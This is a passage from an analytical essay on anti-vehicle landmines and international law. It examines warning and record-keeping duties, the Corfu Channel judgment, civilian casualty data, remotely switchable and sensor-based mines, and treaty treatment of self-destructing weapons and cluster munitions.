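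The rules on records are more precise. For hand-laid mines of either kind, the army must fix the minefield's position from at least two reference points, map its perimeter, and record the number and type of mines, their fuses, their lifetime and when they were laid. The record must also show the exact position of every mine whenever feasible, but for mines in rows the position of the row is enough. For scattered mines, the army need only record an estimated area, normally by its corner points, the number and types of mines, the date and time they were laid, and their self-destruction periods.

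Most of these duties apply to both kinds of mine, but the strictest ones do not:

| Duty under Amended Protocol II | Anti-personnel mines | Anti-vehicle mines |
|---|---|---|
| Warn civilians in advance | Yes, unless circumstances do not permit | Yes, unless circumstances do not permit |
| Record the minefield | Yes | Yes |
| Mark scattered mines on the ground | When feasible | When feasible |
| Fence, mark and monitor hand-laid mines | Generally yes, unless the mines meet the 30-day and 120-day standards | No fixed duty, but the army must consider such measures |
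| Clear hand-laid mines before leaving | Yes, for mines that depend on a fence | No |
| Clear or maintain minefields after active hostilities | Yes | Yes |

Where anti-personnel mines must be fenced, the marking must be durable and visible to a person about to enter, and soldiers must monitor the area to keep civilians out. If enemy action forces the army to leave, these duties lapse until it returns, but the forces that take over must maintain the protections as far as they can. The army must also take feasible measures to stop people from removing or defacing the markings.

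None of this binds an army that lays anti-vehicle mines by hand on a road. The difference is hard to justify by the danger to civilians. *487 casualties of anti-vehicle mines incidents reported in 2017* (2018), an announcement by the Geneva demining centre GICHD, notes that in some states anti-vehicle mines now threaten civilians more than anti-personnel mines do, although international law does little to restrict the use of anti-vehicle mines. Later talks on stricter rules failed.

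An army that marks anti-vehicle mines has to use signs similar to a standard design. The signs are red or orange with a yellow reflecting border, and should carry the word "mines" in a local language and in one of six international ones. A square sign may be as small as 15 centimetres across. A person on foot can easily read a sign that size, but the driver of a loaded lorry needs to notice it early enough to stop.

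The treaty entitles some United Nations missions to more than warning signs. On request, the parties to a conflict must tell the head of a peacekeeping mission where all known minefields in its area are. If a humanitarian mission needs to cross mined ground, the party in control must either point out a safe route, unless fighting prevents this, or clear a lane as far as is necessary and feasible. The treaty gives no equivalent right to villagers who use the same route.

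Records become useful to civilians mainly after active hostilities end. Each party must then use its records to protect civilians in the areas it controls, and hand over those for areas it has lost. But while either side's forces remain on the other's territory, both may withhold records for security reasons. If a war ends in occupation, drivers may therefore wait years for information that an army has had since it laid the mines.

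### Notices to shipping

The treaty on sea mines ties the duty to warn more closely to the loss of human supervision. Under the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), states at war must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping when they use anchored mines. If they stop watching the mines, they must notify ship owners of the danger zones "as soon as military exigencies permit" and inform governments through diplomatic channels. States must also do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time, which the treaty does not specify.

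A navy that watches its minefield can stop a merchant ship from entering it. Once the navy leaves, it must warn ships by issuing a notice. It may delay the notice for military reasons but must still give it, whereas an army on land could read "unless circumstances do not permit" as excusing it from giving any warning at all. Neutral states that mine their own coasts must announce the position in advance, with no exception for military needs. After a war, each state must also tell a former enemy where it laid anchored mines off that enemy's coast.

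The treaty binds the parties to a war only if all of them have joined it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it also covers only contact mines, which excludes modern mines that react to a ship without touching it. Warnings are also unusually well suited to shipping, because ship owners are fairly few, plan their routes and know where to look for notices, while a family driving home to its village may have nowhere to look.

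### The Corfu Channel case

The best-known judgment on mine warnings concerns a peacetime incident. On 22 October 1946, four British warships left the Greek island of Corfu and sailed north through the strait between it and Albania. The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine in Albanian waters, and the destroyer *Volage* hit another while towing it back. According to Britain, the explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 anchored mines in the same place.

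In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines in Albanian waters. Britain alleged that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's agreement, but the court found the evidence too weak for so serious a charge. It also refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines simply because they were in its waters.

The court inferred Albania's knowledge of the minefield from circumstantial evidence. Albania had been watching the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. The court's experts calculated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. The experts also ran a test on a moonless night, in which observers at the monastery where Albania had kept a lookout post saw and heard a boat pass without lights. The court concluded that nobody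 could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

Because Albania knew of the minefield, it had to notify shipping in general that the minefield existed and warn the approaching warships of the immediate danger. The court based these duties on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war" and the principle that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. It did not rely on the Hague convention, which applies only in wartime.

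The court also considered whether Albania had time to give a warning. If the mines had been laid only the night before, a general notice might have come too late. But lookouts reported the ships at about one o'clock and *Saumarez* hit the mine just before three, so the coastal authorities had almost two hours to warn the ships. The authorities did nothing, and the court held Albania responsible for the deaths and damage and liable to pay compensation.

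Albania was responsible even though nobody had shown that it laid any of the mines. The same reasoning could apply on land to an army that takes over a sector, learns of a minefield on a road and tells nobody. Its state might be responsible for failing to warn, whoever laid the mines and whether or not the original attack was still going on. The comparison is limited because the case concerned a state in peacetime, not an officer in a war. But by calling considerations of humanity "more exacting" in peace, the court implied that they still apply in war.

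Anyone who knows about a minefield can meet the duty to give general notice, but the duty to warn a particular ship or bus requires someone to be watching, and most mined roads have no lookout.

### Who drives over anti-vehicle mines?

The most detailed evidence comes from four yearly counts by GICHD and SIPRI, based on reports from demining organisations and the press. The counts, each titled *Global mapping and analysis of anti-vehicle mine incidents in [year]*, cover 2015 (Bjertén-Günther, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016), 2016 (Bjertén-Günther, Hofmann and colleagues, 2017), 2017 (Asylbek Kyzy, Hofmann and colleagues, 2018) and 2018 (Hofmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2019). The percentages below leave out casualties whose status nobody recorded.

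| Year | Incidents | Casualties | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 178 | 598 | 63% |
| 2016 | 181 | 423 | 48% |
| 2017 | 169 | 487 | 56% |
| 2018 | 199 | 569 | 53% |

The figure for 2018 may be too low, because the status of 140 casualties was unknown. Most of these were in Yemen, where every casualty of known status was a civilian. If all 140 were civilians, the civilian share would be 65 per cent.

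Newer casualty totals do not separate out anti-vehicle mines, so it is unclear whether these mines hurt more people now than in 2018. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports at least 6,279 casualties in 2024, 90 per cent of them civilians, but this figure covers all landmines and explosive remnants of war. The total of 6,929 for 2025 does not separate out anti-vehicle mines either.

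Civilians also fare worse than peacekeepers when their vehicles hit a mine. In 2018, 48 per cent of the casualties in incidents with civilian vehicles died. Incidents with peacekeepers' vehicles caused 47 casualties and no deaths, presumably because many of those vehicles were armoured.

The counts do not show how often the vehicle was on an unmarked road. Hofmann and colleagues treated a location on a road outside a city as one sign that a press report was about an anti-vehicle mine, so even the share of incidents on roads would partly depend on how they chose cases. They could identify the type of factory-made mine, at least provisionally, in only 30 of the 199 incidents in 2018. The figures also rarely show who laid a mine or whether anyone had recorded it.

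A more basic problem with judging warnings from casualty figures is that the figures leave out drivers who see a sign and turn round. In Western Sahara, for example, Morocco's long sand wall is one of the most densely mined places in the world, especially on its eastern side, yet a large majority of the incidents with a known location happened to the west of it. People may be avoiding the side they know to be dangerous, or there may be more traffic in the west.

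### How warnings fail

Individual cases are more informative than the totals, and several involve people who had strong reasons to travel. In northern Chad, where Libyan forces laid large numbers of mines before they withdrew in 1994, anti-vehicle mines killed or injured 47 people in 2017. Asylbek Kyzy and colleagues report that nearly two thirds of the casualties were gold miners, who usually travel 10 to 20 to a vehicle. The government had banned gold mining there at the end of 2013, but miners began to return in 2016. Since the ban did not keep them away, warning signs are unlikely to do so. Many miners in the original gold rush had also come from other countries, so they could not rely on local knowledge of the roads.

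Local knowledge can mislead people too. In Cambodia, farm machinery set off 16 of the 18 mines in the 2015 count. Incidents peaked in May and June, when farmers plough and plant, and there were none from July to September. Bjertén-Günther and colleagues note that tractors set off anti-vehicle mines in places where traditional farming never revealed them. A family that has worked a field by hand for years without an explosion may reasonably regard it as safe, even though a tractor could still set off a mine there.

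In Yemen, deminers had cleared a narrow lane along a mined road so that people could reach the villages. In February 2019 a vehicle working for the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation, left the lane and hit a mine, which injured two people. It was delivering biscuits for 1,717 children at four schools. The organisation suspended its work while it established what had happened. Its caution was sensible, but civilians also suffer when people heed the danger, because food stops reaching the villages along a road that everyone avoids.

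Signs and fences deteriorate as well. Villagers may take the posts and wire for their own use, plants may grow over a sign, and soldiers may remove it to mislead the enemy. If the front has moved on, perhaps nobody will replace it. Amended Protocol II's rule against removing markings protects only the fences around anti-personnel mines, so it does not cover those around anti-vehicle mines.

Records can burn with a headquarters or stay with a defeated army. They also become inaccurate when people move the mines, which may end up on roads that have no minefield map. Asylbek Kyzy and colleagues quote research by the Small Arms Survey and Conflict Armament Research, two organisations that trace weapons, which found that people dug up mines in northern Chad between 2005 and 2010 and exported them to Libya and Niger. Even an accurate record protects drivers only if somebody uses it to put up signs,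 issue warnings or clear the mines.

Scattered mines are particularly hard to mark because nobody knows exactly where the danger ends. A few mines may lie outside the recorded corners, so a driver who goes round signs placed there may still hit one. Placing the signs further out closes more farmland. In many cases nobody can put up signs, because the crew has fired the mines into territory that its army does not hold. Mines with a 4-hour timer may expire before anyone could reach them, so a radio message or a telephone call to the village is likely to be the only practical warning.

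An army may also choose not to give a warning, because a sign that a bus driver can read will also alert a tank driver. An ambush depends on secrecy, so the treaty's exception probably covers it. But armies often lay mines to block or delay the enemy, and a minefield that the enemy knows about can do that too. The treaty uses the term "phoney minefield" for mine-free ground made to look mined, which can delay a column only if the enemy believes that the mines are real. The commander at the bridge, who needs to delay a column for two days, might therefore lose little by marking the road. A commander who claims the exception should be able to say what secrecy would achieve there.

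Any need for secrecy also tends to end early. Once a mine has destroyed the first tank, the enemy knows about the minefield, so the army may no longer have a good reason to stay silent, and its silence endangers mainly civilians. It is then too late for an advance warning, but the separate duty to take all feasible precautions continues.

### Civilians who drive past the sign

Civilians who ignore a warning keep their legal protection. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I protects civilians unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities, and driving past a warning sign is not direct participation. Article 57 also states that nothing in it authorises attacks on civilians, so an army that has given a warning may not treat everyone who stays on the road as a target.

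If a driver reads a clear sign, has another road and goes on anyway, that choice may affect how much blame the driver deserves, but it cannot settle whether the passengers accepted the risk. In April 2015 a bus hit a mine near the village of N'Tillit in Mali, and the explosion killed four civilians and injured 28. Even if a driver in such a case had seen a warning, most passengers would have had no say in the route.

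The commander therefore has to estimate how many people will drive on despite the warning, and count them when judging the expected harm. On a busy road, even a very good warning may not be enough. If 20 civilian vehicles use a road each day and signs turn back 19 of them, one a day still reaches the mines on average. The chance that at least one does so within 48 hours is about 86 per cent (1 − e^(−2)). Signs work better on quiet roads, where the risk is already lower. On the farm track considered earlier, with one vehicle every ten days, equally good signs would reduce the 48-hour risk from 18 per cent to 1 per cent.

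These figures assume that each driver is equally likely to obey. But those who drive on will often be those with the strongest reasons, such as a farmer whose only field lies beyond the mines or a family taking a child to hospital. Some of them will make the same journey every day.

A warning can count for or against the commander afterwards. It is evidence of an attempt to spare civilians and makes it harder to argue that the commander meant to hit them, but it also shows that the commander knew civilians used the road. If a patrol finds fresh tyre tracks between the signs each morning, the commander knows that the warning is not working and has to block the road, post soldiers there or remove the mines, if feasible.

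## Can better sensors or a remote link restore control?

Even with timers, careful siting and warnings, an ordinary anti-vehicle mine fires at anything heavy enough, and nobody can stop it from a distance. Manufacturers now offer a remedy for each problem, and an army can buy either one without the other. Better sensors can narrow what the mine fires at, so that a bus may pass unharmed. A radio link can let a person switch the mine off when the traffic or the course of the war changes.

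### From weight to several sensors

Article 36 argued in 2012 that a victim-activated weapon can be kept from striking civilians only if its mechanism does not respond to them or somebody keeps them away from it. Article 36 thought the first option extremely challenging, if not impossible, and noted that the treaty talks had hardly discussed it.

Raising a weight sensor's threshold can spare cars, but it cannot separate tanks from loaded lorries. A tank spreads its weight over two long tracks while a lorry rests on a few tyres, so the lorry may press harder on any one spot of the road.

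Several sensors together can do better than one, since few civilian vehicles resemble a tank in every respect. Suppose a mine tests weight, shape, heat and sound, and that one heavy civilian vehicle in ten would pass each test. If the results were independent, only one in 10,000 would pass all four. But a vehicle that passes one test is more likely to pass the next. A tracked excavator, for example, is heavy, runs on tracks and has a large diesel engine. Multiplying the error rates therefore gives too low a figure, as it does for a timer and a back-up that share a defect.

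Requiring a vehicle to pass all four tests also lets more tanks through. If a tank passes each test 95 per cent of the time, it passes all four only 81 per cent of the time, so the mine does not fire at nearly one tank in five. A designer could let the mine fire when a vehicle passes at least three tests. It would then fire at almost 99 per cent of tanks, but also at 37 in 10,000 civilian vehicles instead of one in 10,000, even if the tests were independent. A commander who expects an armoured attack has reason to prefer the looser setting.

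### PARM and its imagined successor

Sauer bases his case for smarter mines on a German weapon from the 1980s, the *Panzerabwehrrichtmine*, or PARM. It is an off-route mine. It stands on a tripod beside the road and fires a warhead into the side of a passing tank. The trigger is a thin fibre-optic cable, and pressure on the cable changes the amount of light in it. A tank compresses the cable enough to fire the mine, but a car can cross safely. The mine deactivates itself after a period of time, but nobody can switch it off remotely.

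Sauer sees a real risk that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in a tyre could set off PARM, because the pebble would press unusually hard on one point of the cable. The cable would be working properly, but it measures pressure, which is only loosely related to what the commander wants to destroy.

He then imagines a successor whose target profiles include the Russian T-72 tank. A heat-sensitive camera would supply images to a machine-learning model, which would classify the object by its size, its silhouette and whether it had tracks and a turret. The mine would also check the object's heat, exhaust, sound and pressure on the cable. It would fire only if everything matched a T-72, and soldiers could activate or deactivate it over an encrypted network.

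Sauer has himself argued that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. He replies that armies already accept this in anti-tank mines, where the mechanism selects the target and fires, whether that mechanism is a cable or a computer. The successor would still do both, but its sensors would make the results easier to foresee and its switch would let people retake control, so it would be fairer to hold them responsible for what happened. He concludes that more autonomy means more human control in this case, though he calls it a niche case and limits it to stationary weapons with tighter target profiles.

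A mine that identifies targets with a machine-learning model would probably make far fewer mistakes than one triggered by a pressure-sensitive cable, but its remaining mistakes would be harder to foresee. How the cable works is easy to understand, but nobody can list everything the model might classify as a T-72. A commander can only keep excavators off a road after learning that the mine mistakes them for tanks.

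### One error in a million

Sauer asks whether one false positive in a million would be safe enough, or whether it should be one in ten million. The answer depends partly on what is being counted. If 50 such mines lay along a road used by 20 civilian vehicles a day, and every mine assessed every vehicle, they would make 30,000 assessments in 30 days. At one error per million assessments, the chance of at least one wrongful explosion in that time would be about 3 per cent, and at one per ten million, about 0.3 per cent.

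Either figure would be a big improvement on a pressure mine, which would almost certainly hit the first heavy vehicle to reach it. But both are valid only if errors are random. If the model misclassifies one make of combine harvester as a tank, it may do so every time, at all 50 mines, throughout the harvest.

It would also be hard to show that a mine met the standard. By the same arithmetic as for the timer tests, showing an error rate below one in a million would take about three million independent trials without an error. Testers could run recorded images through the software, but recordings made on a dry test range would be weak evidence of how it would perform on a muddy road at night.

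An enemy can also study the mine and try to fool it. Sauer cites research in which small changes to an image caused computer vision to fail. He wonders whether a new mine should keep the fibre-optic cable as a fallback, so that an enemy could not trick the software into firing at a minivan. He considers such questions political as well as technical, and expects armed forces to settle them differently depending on their standards and safety culture.

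### The right tank at the wrong moment

Even a mine that always distinguished tanks from lorries could make an unlawful strike. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who have clearly shown that they intend to surrender. If the crew of a T-72 drives towards the enemy's lines with the hatches open and a white flag flying, the tank still weighs, looks and sounds like a T-72, so the mine's sensors would identify it as a target.

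An ambulance may also be next to the tank when the tank reaches the mine. A mine that checks only whether a tank is present would fire even if the harm to the patients outweighed the value of destroying the tank. The ambulance might also match the target profile, because some armoured ambulances have the same hulls as troop carriers. A designer could program the mine not to fire when its camera detected a red cross, but mud may cover the cross, and a heat image may not show it.

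The sensors also cannot identify which side a tank belongs to. Ukraine and Russia both use T-72s, so a mine with this target profile could destroy a friendly tank returning to base.

These cases would still arise under a rule that allowed autonomous weapons to fire only at objects that are military by nature, since a tank remains a military object while its crew surrenders. Better sensors mostly reduce errors in identifying the kind of object on the road. Whether attacking it at that moment is lawful depends on facts that a person might notice if they were watching and could still intervene.

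### A switch for the mine

Remote deactivation lets a person make a mine inoperable by radio, temporarily or permanently. Armies have their own reasons to want it. Sauer mentions that it would let friendly forces cross the minefield at any time and make the mines easier for soldiers to clear and reuse elsewhere.

This military demand is a problem for the view that control before activation is enough. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the American military, argues that people always control lethal autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. All of this is true of an ordinary minefield, yet the army that laid it cannot safely drive across it. If commanders want more control than this to protect their own tanks, it is hard to argue that this much is enough to protect civilians on the same road.

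A working remote link would have helped the commander at the bridge. When the scout reported that the refugees would arrive early, an officer could have used the link to switch the mines off from the far bank, and could no longer have claimed that suspending the attack was not feasible. But the decision would have been hard if the armoured column were following an hour behind the refugees, because switching off the mines might have let it through as well.

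An operator who switches off a minefield also needs to know that every mine has switched off. If each of 200 mines responds to the signal 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them respond is only 13 per cent. On average, two stay live on a road that the officer may now declare open. The mines therefore have to report their status, and soldiers have to treat any that do not as dangerous.

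An operator with a remote link but no view of the road can switch the mines off when a ceasefire is announced, but cannot spare a minibus and still stop the tank behind it. A drone or camera could show the operator the road, but this would only help if someone were watching when the minibus appeared.

### Spider and its override

The best-documented attempt to keep a person in charge of a minefield is Spider, an American system that uses small grenades against people, not vehicles. In its normal mode, touching a tripwire only alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. A control station can manage up to 63 munition units, each with up to six grenade launchers.

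The dispute concerned a second mode, in which whoever touched the wire set off the grenades. DOT&E's *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, a 2005 assessment by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes a control unit that let the operator either keep a person in the loop or direct the munitions to "act autonomously in response to intruders". American officials insisted that the autonomous mode would not be the primary use, according to JURIST's *US considers new 'networked munitions', rejects treaty banning landmines* (2005).

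Human Rights Watch's *Development and Production of New Landmines* calls this feature a "battlefield override" and argues that it made Spider incompatible with the Mine Ban Treaty, which the United States has not joined. It also quotes the Pentagon's defence of the feature. In 2001 the Pentagon told Congress that the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a system without the feature would not cope with tactical conditions and electronic countermeasures. In 2004 it added that "the operator can regain control of the munitions at any time".

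These two claims conflict when the enemy is jamming the link. The munitions then have to fire by themselves, and the operator cannot use the link to regain control. The assurance holds only when the operator has chosen the autonomous mode for some other reason, such as being too busy to respond to each alert.

The mode still had an advantage over an ordinary mine. An operator could keep the munitions under command for weeks and release them only when an assault began, using much more recent information than the engineers had when they laid the field. But the assault might cut the link or drive the operator away, and the munitions would then stay in the autonomous mode until their timers or batteries ran out.

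By 2016 the Army's description of Spider ruled out the override. Its product manager, Lieutenant Colonel O'Neal Williams, told Gourley (2016), in *US Army tests Spider 1A (video)*, that anti-personnel mines could no longer be victim-activated and that a person "has to actually press the button". But the Pentagon had called the override a software feature, so an outsider could not tell from the hardware whether a particular Spider had it. The same would be true of an anti-vehicle version, and the Mine Ban Treaty would give an army no reason to leave the autonomous mode out of that version. The Pentagon planned such a weapon in the early 2000s, the Intelligent Munitions System, which was to work against both vehicles and people, either autonomously or under an operator's control.

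An operator who fires a mine remotely may not know whom it will hit. Human Rights Watch asked how a soldier using Matrix, a related system that fired existing mines by radio, could identify a target from a great distance. An Army manager replied that Matrix relied on cameras, infrared sensors and visual identification, with no tripwires. Spider did use tripwires, and a later DOT&E assessment listed as an advantage that operators gained information when "threat personnel" touched them, but a shepherd who touched one would send the same signal.

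The equipment was also less dependable than its purpose required. The Army originally wanted a 96 per cent chance that the control station of a newer version would run a field for 72 hours without an essential failure. In June 2018 it lowered the requirement to 91 per cent, and DOT&E put the station's performance in tests at 81 per cent. If the failure rate stayed constant, the chance of getting through 30 days without such a failure would be about 12 per cent. Not every failure would cost the operator control, and soldiers can repair equipment, but a commander could not count on having the link for a whole month. DOT&E had also found cyber vulnerabilities, which matter because anyone who broke into the link might be able to operate the minefield. The Army had mitigated most of them by August 2017.

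### When the link fails

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article on drones from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, says that keeping a person in the loop requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. It argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three, and that jamming routinely cuts the link in a belt some 15 to 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front. An army would want to lay many of its mines in such a belt.

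A designer therefore has to choose in advance what the mine does when it loses contact.

If the mine stays live when its remote link is jammed, the road remains blocked and the enemy gains nothing by jamming it. But the mine then works like an ordinary one, with no remote control, and this will probably happen during heavy fighting, when civilians may be fleeing. The enemy could therefore disable the switch that a commander had relied on when judging the risk to those civilians.

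If a mine switches off when it loses its remote link, civilians are safer, but the enemy can open the road with a jammer. An army that depends on the minefield to stop an invasion will not readily accept this. The drawback is smaller if the mine can become active again once contact returns, because a short fault then leaves only a short gap in the defences.

If mines self-destructed as soon as they lost contact, deminers would have less to find, but a jammer or a flat battery in the control station could destroy the whole minefield. Self-destruction makes more sense as a last step, after a mine has been out of contact for a long time.

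As a compromise, the mine could stay live for a fixed period after its last contact, much like the hour that the 1907 Hague convention allowed drifting mines. With a six-hour limit, the chance of a civilian vehicle reaching a mine on the quiet farm track before the mine switched off would be about 2 per cent. On a road with 20 civilian vehicles a day, about five would arrive in that time.

Any such rule conflicts with the wish to keep mines hidden. PARM NextGen, a real successor to PARM, communicates only when its user demands it, to reduce the enemy's chance of finding or jamming it, according to the manufacturer's announcement in Hardthöhen-Kurier, *TDW unveils PARM NextGen counter-mobility effector* (2024). A mine that receives no signal for a day cannot distinguish jamming from an operator's choice not to transmit. The operator could transmit a signal every few hours to keep the mines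 active, but this would give the enemy more to detect.

Sauer leaves open whether a mine should stay live or switch off when its link fails, but the answer should depend on why the commander thought it acceptable to lay the mine. If the mine would have been lawful on that road without a remote switch, it can stay live. If the risk to civilians was acceptable only because of the switch, the mine has to switch itself off.

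### What armies are buying

Some European armies already have mines with a remote link. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence has announced the delivery of €5.9 million worth of Sentry mines from the Finnish company Forcit Defence. Soldiers can deactivate them remotely, either temporarily or permanently, and the ministry states that the equipment recognises hostile targets. The control unit also records each mine's position and alerts the operator if a mine moves, according to EDR Magazine's *Mine warfare looms large as peer warfare returns to the cards*. This would help keep records accurate when people dig up mines. The Czech army is to receive at least 10,000 Sentry mines over seven years, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Czech Army to receive SENTRY anti-tank mines from Finnish manufacturer Forcit Defence*.

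Lithuania plans to spend far more. Defense News' *Lithuania to lay antitank mines along its borders with Belarus, Russia* (2025) reports a ten-year budget of over €800 million for anti-tank mines and related systems. It is unclear how many of these mines will have a remote link.

Germany, Latvia and Norway have ordered more of the older PARM mine, whose military name is DM22. Deliveries under their joint agreement are due to start in 2027, according to Defense Mirror's *Germany, Latvia & Norway Sign Deal to Obtain DM 22 Anti-tank Mines* (2025). The same manufacturer also offers PARM NextGen, which replaces the fibre-optic trigger that worried Sauer with vibration, acoustic and infrared sensors. Soldiers can arm or disarm it by radio from several hundred metres away. The three governments may have chosen the older model for speed, since Germany began reordering the DM22 to replace mines it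 had given to Ukraine.

Latvia has also bought Skorpion 2, which scatters mines from a distance, and signed a memorandum in February 2026 on a factory that should produce anti-tank mines from 2028, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Memorandum of Understanding signed for the establishment of an anti-tank mine production* (2026). MILMAG's *Defence & Space* reports that Sweden ordered Skorpion 2 in July 2026. Shephard's *Strengthening Baltic defence capabilities*, an industry-sponsored article, lists programmable self-destruction and self-neutralisation among Skorpion 2's features.

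The United States has fielded anti-vehicle mines with onboard sensors before fielding the remote link. In 2021 the Army planned a family of these mines that would be networked to people at a remote control station, according to The War Zone's *The Army wants networked mines that leap up to attack the tops*. The first to reach soldiers was the XM204, which a cavalry regiment in Germany received on 4 December 2025. The Army announcement *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release* (Chambers, 2026) describes sensors that detect enemy vehicles and timers that destroy the munitions, but mentions no remote switch. Soldiers can recover the weapon only if they have not armed it.

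Two days before that delivery, the Department of War had authorised the armed services to buy systems that people can activate remotely when a threat is imminent or probable and deactivate when it subsides. It made timers compulsory but asked for remote activation and deactivation only "where feasible and affordable".

| Buyer or user | Weapon | Can people switch it off remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, Czech Republic | Sentry | Yes |
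| Germany, Latvia, Norway | PARM DM22 | No |
| Latvia, Sweden | Skorpion 2 | No such feature announced for the mines; they expire automatically |
| United States | XM204 | No such feature announced; it has self-destruct timers |
| Ukraine | Zmiyar control system | An operator controls the mines by radio |

Ukraine is converting mines it already has. Militarnyi's *Up to 200 Mines per One Controller* describes how the company Zmiyar has fitted mine fuzes with radios and sensors that report events in the minefield to an operator, who makes the decision. One controller can handle 200 mines. The operator can manage that many when switching off the whole field, but the task is far harder if several vehicles arrive at once and each needs a separate decision.

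Little reliable public information exists on whether Russia fielded anti-vehicle mines with a remote link in 2025 or 2026. An army that can block a road with large numbers of simple mines, as Russia did in 2023, has little military need for better sensors. It will want a remote switch mainly if it expects to use the road itself.

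## Where has the law accepted built-in limits, and where has it refused them?

Governments have had to decide several times whether a weapon becomes acceptable because it destroys or disables itself. In 1997 they banned all anti-personnel mines, including those with timers. In 2008 they exempted a few sensor-guided weapons from a ban on cluster munitions, partly because these weapons destroy themselves. Talks on timers for anti-vehicle mines failed after five years, from 2001 to 2006. Since 2025, several governments have dropped mine limits they had previously accepted.

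### Anti-personnel mines

Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* reproduces the Mine Ban Treaty's definition, which covers any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that "will incapacitate, injure or kill one or more persons". The definition applies regardless of how long the mine stays active.

The United States sought an exception to the Mine Ban Treaty for self-destructing anti-personnel mines. The other governments refused, and the United States never joined. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2021), the Clinton administration declined to sign because the treaty would have stopped American forces using anti-personnel mines in the demilitarised zone in Korea.

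The main objection to these mines still applied when they had timers. As Article 36 points out, no inherent characteristic distinguishes a soldier from a civilian, so a mine that responds to people will respond to both for as long as it is active. An exception would also have favoured the few armies that already had such mines, and other governments might have asked for their own exceptions.

For weapons used against people, the treaty still permits munitions that a soldier fires on command, but it does not allow a timer to replace the soldier's decision at the moment of force.

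Anti-vehicle mines fall outside the ban on anti-personnel mines because they are designed to be set off by vehicles. The ban's definition does not mention self-deactivation, though commentators sometimes say this feature keeps anti-vehicle mines lawful. The ban therefore covers an anti-personnel mine that expires after four hours but not an anti-vehicle mine that stays live for decades.

### Anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off

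The boundary between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines depends on the word "designed", which governments interpret differently. Some anti-vehicle mines have a tilt rod, a mast that fires the mine when a vehicle pushes it over. The experts at the ICRC's 2001 meeting noted that on some models a force of 1.5 kg is enough, so a person who walks into the mast may set off the mine. The treaty allows such a mine if "designed" refers to what the manufacturer intended, but bans it if the word refers to what the mechanism responds to.

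Germany judges a mine by what can set it off. In a 2005 letter quoted in the ICRC's (2006) table of national positions, a German official wrote that anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off by accident "have to be treated as anti-personnel mines". Ireland and eight other states had supported a similar interpretation in January 2000. Canada's law, published by the Department of Justice Canada, covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person. Under that wording, an anti-vehicle mine counts as an anti-personnel mine if soldiers alter it by fitting a fuze that reacts to a footstep, whatever its manufacturer intended.

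A related dispute concerns anti-handling devices, which set off a mine when somebody tries to remove it. Under the treaty, a mine meant for vehicles does not become an anti-personnel mine "as a result of being so equipped". But the treaty defines the device as one that activates when somebody tries "to tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb" the mine. A device so sensitive that it fires when a farmer accidentally hits the mine with a hoe arguably does not fit that definition, so the exception would not cover the mine. In 2000 the treaty's members could not agree to work towards a common understanding, or even to set up informal expert work on these questions, so the ICRC offered to host its own meeting.

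The experts at that meeting discussed pressure mines that go off at only 10 kg. Some strongly recommended a minimum of 150 kg. One argument for a threshold of about this size was that the lightest military vehicle, a dispatch rider's motorcycle, weighs 175 to 225 kg with its rider. Others objected that armies would respond by building vehicles that press more lightly on the ground. Defenders of a threshold replied that nobody was likely to modify an entire fleet to do this.

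Several experts thought that a mine fired only by a tripwire should count as an anti-personnel mine even if its makers call it an anti-vehicle mine. They also warned that a person can easily activate a fibre-optic cable, and advised against using one as the only fuze. The German mine PARM has such a trigger. If even a car can cross its cable safely, as Sauer writes, PARM passes Germany's test, but only because its sensor needs so much pressure.

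Under either interpretation, a timer does not change whether a mine is lawful. On Germany's view, a tilt-rod mine would be unlawful for the treaty's members even if it expired after four hours, and a mine with a 200 kg threshold would be lawful even without a timer.

### Cluster munitions with sensors

A cluster munition releases a number of smaller explosive charges, called submunitions, over an area. In the text published by the United Nations, each party to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use such weapons. However, the convention's definition leaves out a munition that meets all of these conditions:

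- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kg;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The convention sets these requirements to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The limits on the number of submunitions and on each one's target reduce the area effects, and the two electronic mechanisms address the risk from submunitions that fail to explode. The minimum weight presumably rules out the small, simple charges that older cluster munitions scattered by the hundred.

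These conditions set no maximum failure rate, but the limit on the number of submunitions also limits how many duds a munition is likely to leave. If 5 per cent of submunitions failed, a munition with nine would leave 0.45 duds on average, while one with 600 would leave 30. The exemption therefore depends less on the reliability of the mechanisms than it first appears to.

The mechanisms also do a simpler job than a mine's timer, which has to end a danger that may already have lasted for weeks. A sensor-fuzed submunition scans for a target only as it descends, soon after a crew has chosen the time and place. Self-destruction matters if the submunition finds no target or fails to fire.

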